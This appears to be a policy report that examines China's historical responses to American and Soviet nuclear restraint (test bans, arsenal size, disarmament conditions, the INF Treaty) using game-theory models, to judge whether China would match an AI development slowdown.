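# How China has responded when rivals held back on weapons, and what that suggests for an AI slowdown

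## What it means to match or exploit a rival's restraint

An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies and governments develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A standing objection in the United States is that if American developers slow down, Chinese developers may carry on and overtake them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a bipartisan sentiment that the country must not lose the AI race, and that any regulation must therefore preserve its ability to outcompete China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously racing, at least in public, but may feel compelled to if talk of a race takes hold. No American government has ordered a slowdown, so there is no direct evidence of whether China would slow down too.

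The closest thing to a record of how China might respond to an AI slowdown is its response to restraint on weapons. For some sixty years the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and others have at times stopped testing, building or exporting particular weapons, and China has had to decide whether to do the same. Restraint here means not doing something militarily useful that a state could do. It is unilateral when one state holds back without a promise from its rival, and mutual when two or more hold back together, by treaty or by parallel pledges. Russia proposed parallel pledges in September 2025, when it offered to keep to the limits of its last nuclear treaty with the United States for a year after the treaty expired. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the offer included no verification (ways to check that the parties keep an agreement), and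 Washington apparently let the deadline pass without replying.

### Four ways to answer restraint

Matching a rival's restraint means showing comparable restraint because the rival did. Exploiting it means using it to gain ground that would otherwise have been contested. Suppose two bakeries on the same street open on Sundays until the older one stops. The newer bakery matches that restraint if it also closes on Sundays because the older one did, and it may reopen if the older one does. It exploits the restraint if it stays open and picks up the Sunday customers it used to have to compete for.

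A state may continue an activity after its rivals stop and accept a ban only once its own programme is finished, which this report calls late joining. A state may also show restraint for its own reasons, such as doctrine, cost or lack of need, and would then have held back whatever its rivals did.

Someone who sees two bakeries closed on a Sunday can't tell whether the second closed to match the first or because it had no staff. If they see this long after the first bakery closed, they also can't tell whether the second kept trading for a while before joining. The first bakery's closure achieved something only if its neighbour is matching it. If the neighbour joined late, the first bakery lost a year or two of trade. If the neighbour had no staff, the first bakery lost nothing to it but had no influence on it either.

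### What the payoffs look like

A government's best response to a rival's restraint depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both sides hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares two similar rankings that lead to opposite behavior. In the tables below, 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, and each cell gives China's payoff first and the American payoff second.

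Prisoner's dilemma:

| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| China races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Stag hunt:

| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| China races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the United States holds back, China gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, so it races. If the United States races, China gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it still races. American restraint raises China's payoff from racing from 2 to 4 but does not change its best move.

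In Rousseau's stag hunt, a group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can run off after a rabbit, which he likes less than venison, and then the others go hungry. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that mutual restraint now ranks above racing while the other side holds back. China therefore does best to hold back if the United States does (4 against 3) and to race if the United States races (2 against 1). The chief obstacle to mutual restraint is doubt about what the other side will do. If Beijing puts the probability of American restraint at *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. (Jervis's numbers are only an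 order of preference, so these thresholds are illustrations.) In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more whatever the value of *p*.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives such rivalries most strongly, so he reasoned that a state that can withstand being cheated need not move first and can wait to see what the other side does. By this logic, a unilateral halt that everyone can observe should test which game the rival is playing, because a rival would follow in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

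The test is imperfect, though, because both players in a prisoner's dilemma still prefer joint restraint (3) to a joint race (2), and each would give up the ability to cheat if the other did too. So China could ignore a unilateral halt and later sign a verified ban on the same activity without its preferences having changed. Jervis added that if the two sides expect to face each other indefinitely, the prisoner's dilemma starts to resemble the stag hunt, since cheating now would hurt the cheater later.

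How a state ranks the possible outcomes can also explain why it holds back for its own reasons or joins a ban late. A state that sees little use in more weapons prefers to hold back whatever its rival does. A late joiner starts in a prisoner's dilemma, but once it has the test data it needs, another test is worth little. It then comes to prefer joint restraint to racing alone, and a ban that also binds its rivals becomes attractive.

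Of the two games, some writers on AI have already chosen the stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses it to model an American-Chinese race to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), calling it a "trust dilemma", because the project could start a war, escape control or upset a state's internal politics. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes the same way for artificial general intelligence, giving each side 5 points if neither races, 3 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. Its case for cooperation depends on the leading nations coming to understand the risks. A government that does not believe in the danger has no reason to rank the outcomes this way.

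### Why outsiders cannot see the payoffs

Only a few people in Beijing know the numbers in those tables. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that scholars have to infer the intent behind China's AI rules from public messaging and successive revisions, because China has no open hearings. Scholars of Chinese weapons policy face much the same problem, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, collected some of the harsher American judgments of China before disputing them. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon strategy official early in the first Trump administration, called the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" to reduce nuclear risk. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called China's policy "free-riding at the world's expense", which amounts to exploiting others' restraint.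 Gallagher argues that China has consistently exercised more restraint than it gets credit for. In her account, Chinese strategists do not see nuclear weapons as the highest form of power, so they want fewer of them. In the terms of the tables, her claim is that China would gain less from racing alone than Americans suppose.

Official statements cannot show which of these readings is right. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) claims that China has "always exercised the utmost restraint" over the size of its nuclear force and says it will never join an AI arms race. A government exploiting its rivals' restraint would say the same. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper gives only a limited glimpse of the reasons for China's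 current nuclear build-up.

Conduct is better evidence than words, but it can also mislead. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that are not quite sure how far current technology favours the attacker, and therefore whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Each receives a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of that balance. A state races if its estimate is low enough to clearly indicate a prisoner's dilemma. A state with a somewhat higher estimate leans towards the stag hunt, but it also races, because it thinks there is a fair chance that its rival received a lower estimate and will race. A state with a still higher estimate then has the same reason to race, and so on up the scale, however small the errors are.

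In the model's only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own), both states always race, even when each is certain that the other would cooperate in return. In the simplest version, this requires that a state loses more by holding back alone than it gains by matching the other's restraint instead of exploiting it. A message from one side does not prevent the race.

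Real rivals have signed arms treaties, so the model cannot describe every case. It does show that a state's motive cannot easily be inferred from its conduct, since a state that kept racing may have preferred to stop. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* raises an older, broader objection, that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. This section uses them only to state exactly what someone means by calling China a free-rider or a partner in waiting.

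### The treaties, the pledges and who decides

In its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, distinguishes signing a treaty from ratifying or acceding to it. A state that signs expresses its willingness to continue the process and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A signatory consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but is for states that never signed. A moratorium is weaker than any of these because it is a declared halt that is not legally binding and that a state can end at will.

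| Treaty | What it does | China |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and leaves underground tests legal | Never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (1968) | Commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament | Acceded 1992 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons | Acceded 1984 |
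| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; the United States withdrew in 2019 | Not a party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Signed 1993, ratified 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Bans all nuclear test explosions; not yet in force | Signed 1996, not ratified |
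| New START (in force 2011) | Capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, with on-site inspections | Not a party |

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, lapsed on 5 February 2026. Sobhan (2026) reported in *New START* that this left the two countries with no limits on their nuclear stockpiles for the first time in decades. China has never been party to any agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

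The NPT recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All five practise deterrence, which means persuading a possible attacker that an attack would do it more harm than good. China has long described its force as a minimum deterrent, just large enough for some weapons to survive an attack and strike back. When it first tested a nuclear weapon, in 1964, it also pledged never to be the first to use one in a conflict, a policy known as no first use. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, China was the first nuclear power to make this pledge.

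The Central Military Commission, the body under Xi Jinping that runs China's armed forces, commands the country's nuclear force. The Department of Arms Control at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs organises policy drafting and treaty negotiations, and works with other departments on compliance. Little is publicly known about how soldiers, diplomats and party leaders settle disagreements.

### Four questions for every case

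Since the payoffs are out of sight, each episode has to go through the same questions, and the answers carry weight only in combination.

Whether China matched or exploited a rival's restraint depends partly on what the rival gave up and whether anyone asked China to follow. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a test ban in 1958, Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations. Beijing, Gallagher writes, assumed that the main purpose was to keep China and France out of the nuclear club. Staying outside an arrangement like that is different from refusing an invitation. The terms of an invitation also matter. In 1982 China promised to stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and to join talks on reductions, if the superpowers first halved their arsenals and permanently stopped all three activities themselves. On paper this was an offer to match,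 but neither superpower was then meeting its conditions, and a sceptic can fairly call it a refusal that required China to give up nothing. A Chinese perspective published by the Arms Control Association (2026) blames Washington, which it says complains that Beijing will not talk but never took Chinese concerns seriously.

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention twelve years after it opened for signature, and the NPT after twenty-four years. These delays prove little about how China responded to its rivals' restraint without knowing whether it was running a weapons programme in the meantime and whether it joined when any such programme ended.

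Joining a treaty is strong evidence that a state is willing to be bound if it gives up something it wants and could have, but weak evidence if it gives up something it has finished with or never wanted. The NPT let China keep every warhead it had, so the loss of weapons can't explain either its long refusal to join or its eventual accession. Signing a treaty without ratifying it requires a state to give up less than full membership does, though it still requires something.

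A state may also hold back because of money, fear of sanctions, its standing among developing countries or lack of need, and an outsider may mistake this for a response to a rival's restraint. Between 1978 and 1984 Chinese military spending fell from 4.6 to 2.1 per cent of gross national product, but the superpowers' arms race was near its peak, so China had no rival's restraint to match. Gallagher traces the cut to Deng Xiaoping's judgement that a large world war was unlikely in the next twenty years and that the economy should come first.

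## China's small nuclear arsenal, 1964 to 2019

China exploded its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 at the Lop Nor test site in Xinjiang, in the country's far north-west. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, explained why China had built the bomb and what it would not do with it.

Part of the explanation concerned an act of restraint by China's rivals, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a year earlier. Beijing called it "a big fraud" that protected a three-country monopoly, and pointed out that the Americans had since carried out several dozen tests underground, where the treaty still allowed them. It claimed that China would not have needed nuclear weapons if every country had agreed to destroy them. It then pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time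 and under any circumstances", and proposed a summit at which the nuclear powers would promise not to use them against each other or against countries that had none.

China gave up little by making the promise in 1964, since a country that had tested one device had nothing to gain by striking a superpower first. It is harder to explain why the force China built over the next half-century was so small.

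### Warheads and missiles

China keeps the size of its arsenal secret, so every figure is an outside estimate. The warhead totals below come from Wikipedia's *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*.

| Year | China | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 | 6,129 |
| 1975 | 180 | 19,055 |
| 1985 | 243 | 39,197 |
| 1995 | 234 | 27,000 |
| 2005 | 235 | 17,000 |
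| 2014 | 260 | 7,500 |

The same table gives the United States 31,149 warheads in 1965 and 27,519 in 1975. By 2017, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories in 2017* (2017), the United States had about 4,000, plus 2,800 retired ones. China still had about 260. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that the two superpowers built about 97 per cent of the roughly 125,000 warheads made since 1945.

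Experts disagree about the Chinese figures. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) cites an estimate of 151 warheads for 1985, well below the 243 in the table. *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (Johnston, 1996) uses a rough figure of 300 and warns that the margin of error is very high. Even 300 warheads would have been about 1 per cent of Russia's total at the time.

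Few of China's missiles could reach the United States. According to Fravel and Medeiros, China deployed the first that could, the DF-5, in 1981, seventeen years after its first nuclear test. Until then it had a few tens of shorter-range DF-3 and DF-4 missiles, which could hit the Soviet Far East and perhaps American bases in Asia. It reportedly had only four DF-5s in 1992 and about twenty by the later 1990s. Its bombers could reach only the Russian Far East or Japan. Its one missile submarine, launched in the 1980s, made no deterrent patrols before a refit in the mid-1990s.

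China also kept its warheads apart from its missiles. Lewis (2004), in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, counted about 80 operational warheads, all for land-based missiles and all in storage. He found no tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield.

### How a few missiles can deter

In 1983 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, told the Canadian prime minister that if the superpowers tried to destroy China, they would "also suffer some retaliation". To defeat that threat, an attacker would have to find and destroy every Chinese missile that could reach it, because one survivor could still devastate a city. An attacker unsure of doing so would have to weigh any gain from striking against the risk of losing a city.

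Suppose an attacker fires one warhead at each of 20 missiles, and each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is about 12 per cent (0.9 to the power of 20), compared with 66 per cent if there were only four missiles. But a superpower has enough warheads to fire three at each missile, which cuts each missile's chance of survival to one in a thousand and raises the chance of destroying all 20 to 98 per cent. A few more missiles in known places therefore give little protection against an enemy with thousands of warheads.

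Extra warheads don't help an attacker destroy missiles it can't find, and an attacker that doesn't know how many missiles there are can't be sure it has found them all. China's deterrent depended heavily on this uncertainty. Fravel and Medeiros found that in the 1980s, China's efforts to make its force survivable focused narrowly on decoys and on concealing the number of missiles and their bases.

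The force still had serious weaknesses. Most of the missiles sat in caves, and crews had to roll them out, stand them upright and fuel them, which was a long and complex process, before they could launch. The DF-5s were in fixed silos and took even more fuelling. Storing the warheads separately added another step before launch. China had no radar to warn of incoming missiles. Its commanders relied mainly on radio, which a first strike could knock out, so a crew that survived might never have received the order to fire.

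Chinese leaders seem to have thought that the threat of very little retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. According to Richard Nixon's memoirs, Mao Zedong told the French writer André Malraux in 1967 that nobody could bomb his cities once he had six atomic bombs. This remark is second-hand, but Lewis cites similar thinking by Americans. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer predicted in 1953 that America's 20,000th bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet Union's 2,000th. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, thought that leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war and were unlikely to study in detail how to fight one.

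Lewis thinks Chinese leaders kept warheads in storage because they worried more about losing control of weapons on alert than about a surprise attack. Li (2015) gives a related explanation in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both security against attack and safety from accidents, and Chinese planners weigh the two together. Higher alert would strengthen deterrence but also raise the risk of an accidental launch.

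### No first use in practice

Keeping warheads in storage suggests that China would only strike second, but it does not show that China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is sincere, because a government planning to strike first could take the warheads out beforehand. Many American strategists have doubted the pledge because the Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982 while planning otherwise.

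Better evidence comes from what the Chinese military trained for. According to Fravel and Medeiros, military texts described only one kind of nuclear campaign for the Second Artillery, the branch that ran China's nuclear missiles. This was a counterstrike, which a 2006 textbook said would come only after an enemy nuclear attack. They conclude that the pledge did constrain operations. Hua (1998), in *China's Strategic Missile Programs*, reports that the Second Artillery first practised striking back after a nuclear attack in the winter of 1994, thirty years after China promised to strike only second. Its crews sat through a few hours of simulated bombardment, then fired from an underground facility and hit their targets.

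It is not entirely clear what China's no-first-use pledge rules out. Some Chinese military writings suggest that credible warning of an attack would justify a nuclear response, or that a conventional strike on China's nuclear forces or the Three Gorges Dam might. Officers debated dropping the pledge or adding conditions to it, because accurate conventional missiles could destroy much of the arsenal without anyone using a nuclear weapon. Officials told Fravel and Medeiros that the debate had ended with the policy unchanged.

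No first use also helps explain why China's force was small. Li points out that the United States wants nuclear weapons to limit damage to itself, by destroying an enemy's weapons in a first strike, and to reassure its allies. Both purposes require a large arsenal. China wanted its weapons only to answer a nuclear attack, for which it needed far fewer.

### Did China choose a small force?

Lewis argues that China kept its arsenal small by choice. In his view, it had long had the money and technology to build more, and its posture stayed much the same as the threats around it changed. He attributes the choice to a belief that a small number of warheads deters a nuclear attack however many the other side has.

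Fravel and Medeiros agree with much of this but object to Lewis's method. They criticise his 2007 book for inferring what Chinese leaders believed from the size of the force. If the belief is then used to explain the size, the argument is circular. They relied instead on collections of leaders' speeches, memoirs and conversations.

A few months after the first test, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that China did not want too many bombs and that "to have a few is just fine". In 1978 Deng told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to counterattack. Defence minister Zhang Aiping told the Central Military Commission in 1986 that China's weapons were few and poor compared with others', but that it could strike back. These remarks span more than twenty years, and Zhang was speaking to colleagues rather than to foreigners. But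 most of them come from official collections, whose editors had reason to make China's leaders look consistent.

But one of Deng's remarks also suggests that China lacked the means to build a larger arsenal. In 1975 he told the officials responsible for building China's missiles that the country needed some deterrent force, but added, "We are unable to do too much".

Fravel and Medeiros's second explanation is that hardly anyone in China was in a position to ask for a larger arsenal. The Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that began in 1966, nearly stopped military research. By 1969 the Academy of Military Sciences had lost 70 per cent of its authorised staff. Weapons scientists interpreted Mao's few remarks and turned them into procurement plans, while the Second Artillery looked after the missiles and had little say in strategy. It set up a headquarters research office only in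 1978 and published its first study of how to fight a nuclear campaign in the mid-1980s.

In the United States and the Soviet Union, detailed war plans produced long lists of targets, which led to demands for warheads. China had no such plans for about twenty years. The Chinese term for deterrence, *weishe*, implies using force to intimidate, and officials publicly opposed nuclear deterrence until 1996. The term does not appear in Mao's selected military works.

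Johnston doubted that Mao's remarks could explain so much, because he thought they were too vague. He suspected that the official image of China as a defensive power relying on "people's war" had done more to limit what strategists could say. The vagueness is a problem for any account based on Mao's beliefs, because a few ambiguous sentences can justify many different nuclear forces.

### Was it forced to?

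Hua, who worked at a research institute of the China Aerospace Corporation, one of the country's main missile makers, gives the main argument that a lack of money kept the force small, a pattern he calls "limited development". He traces it to the start of the programme, when leaders decided that a poor country could afford only a few weapons. When Deng decided in 1977 to put the economy first, nuclear missiles fell behind conventional weapons in priority for funding. During the 1980s the military budget grew more slowly than prices. By the late 1990s many missiles were nearing the end of their service lives, and the Second Artillery could not afford to replace them all, so it worked on making them last longer.

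He was disagreeing with Johnston, who had argued in *China's New "Old Thinking"*, published in the winter of 1995–96, that Chinese strategists now wanted a more ambitious force, an idea they called limited deterrence. Such a force can inflict costly damage at every stage of a war, from a battlefield exchange to an attack on cities, so that an enemy sees no stage at which it could win. It needs more weapons of every range, which must be mobile and accurate enough to hit military targets, and satellites that give early warning of an attack. Johnston expected a visible effort in this direction over the following decade or so, limited mainly by budgets and arms control. In his 1996 article he estimated that China already had the technical capacity to expand its nuclear forces two to three times.

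Hua replied that Johnston had picked out strategists who still thought in Cold War terms and ignored those who did not. He cited a 1993 statement by General Liu Huaqing, then China's most senior officer, that the armed forces should live within their means. Johnston had read a large number of internal military sources and found none that explicitly rejected limited deterrence or endorsed a minimum deterrent, though he conceded that secret documents might differ. Hua and Johnston could both be right, since officers may want a larger force that their leaders refuse to fund.

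Hua also had a reason to play down China's capacity. He was trying to persuade American readers that China was not a threat, and an inability to build more weapons would reassure them more than a choice not to, which China could reverse. His account is still plausible for missiles, which were old and difficult to replace, but weaker for warheads. Johnston thought China could already make many more warheads, and Fravel and Medeiros believe it had enough fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that a warhead needs).

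Fravel and Medeiros also point out that from 1967 to 1982 official defence spending took between 14 and 26 per cent of the government's budget. They argue that with that much money China could have mass-produced the DF-3 and DF-4, since it had already developed and deployed both, but it added them only gradually. They admit their case is less clear for the DF-5, a much larger and more complex missile that may simply have been expensive and hard to build.

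The neutron bomb is further evidence that China kept its arsenal small by choice. It is a low-yield weapon that kills mainly by radiation, and China could have used it against Soviet tank columns invading from the north. In 1999 the Chinese government stated that it had developed one by the mid-1980s but never deployed it. Two explanations for this have little to do with money. Li explains that the aim was to master the technology, and that deploying the bomb would have contradicted China's policy of no first use. Fravel and Medeiros find the reason less clear, and suggest that leaders may not have wanted to hand control of such weapons to commanders in the field.

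The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Putting the economy first, as Hua describes, was itself a choice, and Li notes that security arguments normally give way to economic ones in Chinese debates. The useful question is whether China would have built many more warheads if it had been richer.

### What happened when China grew richer

From the mid-1990s China had more money and spent a good deal of it on its armed forces. If poverty had kept the arsenal small, the arsenal should then have grown. By the estimates in the table, it rose only from 234 warheads in 1995 to 260 in 2014, or 11 per cent in nineteen years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, described the improvements to the force as steady but slow, especially compared with China's economic growth. It noted that after half a century of effort the arsenal was still smaller than America's had been in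 1950.

China had the money and factories to build missiles. Fravel and Medeiros report that its conventionally armed short- and medium-range missiles grew from a few hundred in the mid-to-late 1990s to perhaps 1,500, including cruise missiles, by the end of the 2000s. Most of this effort went into preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. During the 1990s the armed forces also rewrote almost all of their doctrine for conventional war, but their nuclear doctrine changed little. Limited deterrence, the more ambitious nuclear strategy that Johnston had found among Chinese strategists, was debated but not adopted.

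The force also improved in other ways. In 2008 China began to deploy the DF-31 and DF-31A, which are road-mobile, solid-fuel missiles. By 2009 it had up to 40 missiles of intercontinental range, compared with four DF-5s in 1992. Military leaders had wanted mobile missiles since the 1970s, but in 1998 Hua described the solid-fuel work as still in development. This fits the constraint account well, since China wanted less vulnerable missiles and took about thirty years to get them.

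On this evidence China chose to have few warheads, but it did not intend its missiles to be so vulnerable, or at least not for so long. Fravel and Medeiros take a similar view, calling the strategy "assured retaliation" rather than minimum deterrence. They mean that China wanted to be certain it could strike back but never committed itself to a particular number of warheads or to targeting only cities.

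Twenty years of slow growth cannot show that China's preference for a small arsenal was permanent. In 2010 Fravel and Medeiros saw little evidence that China planned to build more than 500 warheads, but its build-up since 2020 has made that judgement out of date. A defender of the constraint account could say that the money took a long time to turn into warheads. Still, China could have afforded to gain ground on its rivals during those two decades but did not.

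### Was China answering its rivals?

Between 1975 and 1985 the Soviet arsenal roughly doubled, to more than 39,000 warheads, while China's grew by about a third, to 243. Over the next three decades Moscow cut its total by four-fifths, and China's barely changed. Almost entirely because of those cuts, Moscow's lead fell from about 160 warheads for every Chinese one in 1985 to 29 for every Chinese one in 2014.

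China's force had levelled off by 1985, when the Soviet total was still near its peak, so cuts in its rivals' warhead numbers can't have been the original reason it stayed small. Hua connects the slow development of the force to better relations with Washington and Moscow, which removed much of the reason for the programme. Lower tension may have helped to keep the force small, but Deng had already decided in 1977, about a decade before the cuts began, that a world war was unlikely.

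Johnston noted in advance that if the United States and Russia made deep cuts, China's arsenal would become larger relative to theirs and China would have fewer enemy weapons to target, making it easier to build a war-fighting force. Russia's total then fell by more than 70 per cent between 1995 and 2014, while China added 26 warheads. China may have welcomed the cuts, but it did not use them to catch up.

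The steady size of China's arsenal is therefore better explained by China's own reasons for restraint than by an effort to match the superpowers' reductions or exploit them. If so, those reductions neither prompted China's restraint nor endangered it during those years.

Chinese leaders did say that their rivals' arsenals mattered, however. Deng said in 1981, "We will have more if they have more", although China had no build-up comparable to the Soviet one of those years. Li's reading of China's promise not to join an arms race may explain this. He writes that China was promising not to pile up weapons to compete for global dominance, but kept open the option of building more if a rival's new weapons threatened its ability to retaliate. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, expected American military advances to put strong pressure on China either to expand its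 force or to give up its second-strike posture. China paid most attention to whether enough of its own missiles would survive an attack and reach their targets, and American or Russian warhead cuts did little to settle that.

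## US and Russian missile and warhead cuts that China did not join

Since 1982, Chinese officials have told the superpowers which cuts they would have to make before China joined disarmament talks. They have changed these conditions several times, usually after Washington and Moscow had moved closer to meeting them.

### The 1982 offer and what became of it

In the summer of 1982, at a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament, China offered to stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons once the superpowers had permanently done so and halved their arsenals. It would then also negotiate cuts "according to reasonable proportions and procedures". The plan became known as "three stops and one reduction". *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a collection of essays by Chinese specialists, points out that the plan's first article asked all nuclear states to agree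 not to use nuclear weapons, and to pledge no first use until they had agreed.

American analysts doubted that China expected much to come of it. The CIA's *China at the UN*, written for the session, described Beijing as highly sceptical of disarmament negotiations and worried about what an American deal with Moscow might lead to. It predicted that the Chinese delegation would try to stand apart from the superpowers and win favour in the Third World. *China and Nuclear Arms Control*, a Cold War analysis that an online archive posted in 2023, found that Chinese policy had softened in tone but kept the same goals, including the freedom to expand China's own nuclear forces. That October China conducted an underground nuclear test, its first in a year, according to the Nautilus Institute, a research group. The test did not violate China's offer, because neither superpower had met its terms.

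Five years later, one of those terms came within reach when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, at their Washington summit in December 1987, told their negotiators to work towards a 50 per cent cut in long-range nuclear weapons. In 1988 China replaced its 50 per cent condition with "drastic reductions". *China, Nuclear Weapons, and Arms Control* (Manning, Montaperto and Roberts, 2000), written for a roundtable co-sponsored by the Council on Foreign Relations, traces this and later changes. The table also shows China's position in 2025.

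| Year | China's condition for joining reductions | Where the two largest powers stood |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Both halve their arsenals and stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons | No treaty in force required cuts in long-range weapons |
| 1988 | "Drastic reductions" | Both were working towards a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons |
| 1995 | Cuts far beyond the START II treaty, no first use, no tactical weapons, no missile-defence research, and no American weapons abroad or on alert | START II, signed in 1993, would have allowed each side 3,000 to 3,500 long-range warheads |
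| 1999 | Both "substantially cut down" their arsenals | START II was still not in force |
| 2025 | "Drastic and substantive reductions", then talks "when conditions are ripe" | New START, with its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads each, had ten weeks left to run |

China's condition hardened as a 50 per cent cut came closer. The new wording was also vaguer, because it replaced a halving that anyone could check with a "drastic" reduction and left China to decide what was drastic enough.

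A fairer reading of the change is that the 1982 offer covered whole arsenals, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev were discussing only long-range weapons and would each have kept many thousands of other warheads. The resulting treaty, START I (1991), still allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads, while China had about 240 warheads of all kinds. A Chinese official in 1988 could reasonably have thought that the superpowers were about to claim credit for a cut that left China's position almost unchanged.

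That defence gets weaker with time. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 committed each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. This was well below the START II limits. By 2005 both countries' total stockpiles were less than half their 1985 size. By then China had stopped naming a figure or a list of demands and said it would join when conditions were ripe.

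On a strict reading, the superpowers met only part of the 1982 text. They halved their arsenals and stopped test explosions, but they kept improving their weapons. *Dragon in the Room* (Haynes 2018) found that many Chinese experts consider this the more important failure. These experts think the arms race had moved from quantity to quality, and that fewer but better weapons could be more dangerous because a government might be more willing to use them.

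Manning and colleagues doubted that China's conditions were firm, noting that it had several times dropped strict demands in arms talks once they had won it a concession. They also criticised Washington for never offering China cuts in offensive weapons or limits on missile defences to find out what it would accept. Nobody knows, therefore, whether China meant the conditions as a bargaining position or a polite refusal.

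### Why a small force gains little from a treaty on numbers

Halving its force is a much bigger sacrifice for a small nuclear power than for a large one. The attacker in the previous section's example had about a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20 missiles with one warhead each. If the defender cuts its force to ten, that chance rises to about 35 per cent. If a superpower cuts its force from 1,000 missiles to 500, the attacker's chance of destroying them all stays practically zero.

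An equal ceiling would do little to restrain China. Rust (2025), a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* that New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads when China had deployed only 24. Had China joined on equal terms, it could have deployed more than 60 times as many and stayed within the treaty. A freeze at existing levels would restrain China but make its inferiority permanent. The only numerical deal with obvious appeal for Beijing would require the United States and Russia to come down most of the way to its level, and neither has ever proposed that.

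Any such treaty would also require China to declare how many weapons it has and let others verify the number. China's deterrent has relied on an attacker not knowing that number. Chinese officials told American counterparts that before disclosing anything, they would need confidence that the United States would not use the information to plan a first strike. To get that confidence, they want a mutual no-first-use pledge, which Washington has always declined to give.

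Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, treats all this as a separate arms control tradition, shaped by China's position as the weaker party in an unequal nuclear relationship. Wu, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that this tradition protects China's military modernisation, puts building capability ahead of reassuring others, and keeps secrecy high. Wu's account explains the refusals well, but it also supports much of the American complaint, since a country whose policy is designed to protect modernisation will turn down most limits on it.

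### The missiles that only two countries gave up

The charge that China exploited its rivals' restraint is strongest for medium-range missiles. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, both conventional and nuclear. It still allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of the banned missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

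The treaty grew out of a dispute over missiles in Europe, and nobody asked China to take part. China still benefited, because the Soviet Union had to scrap its SS-20 missiles in Asia, which could reach China, as well as those facing Western Europe.

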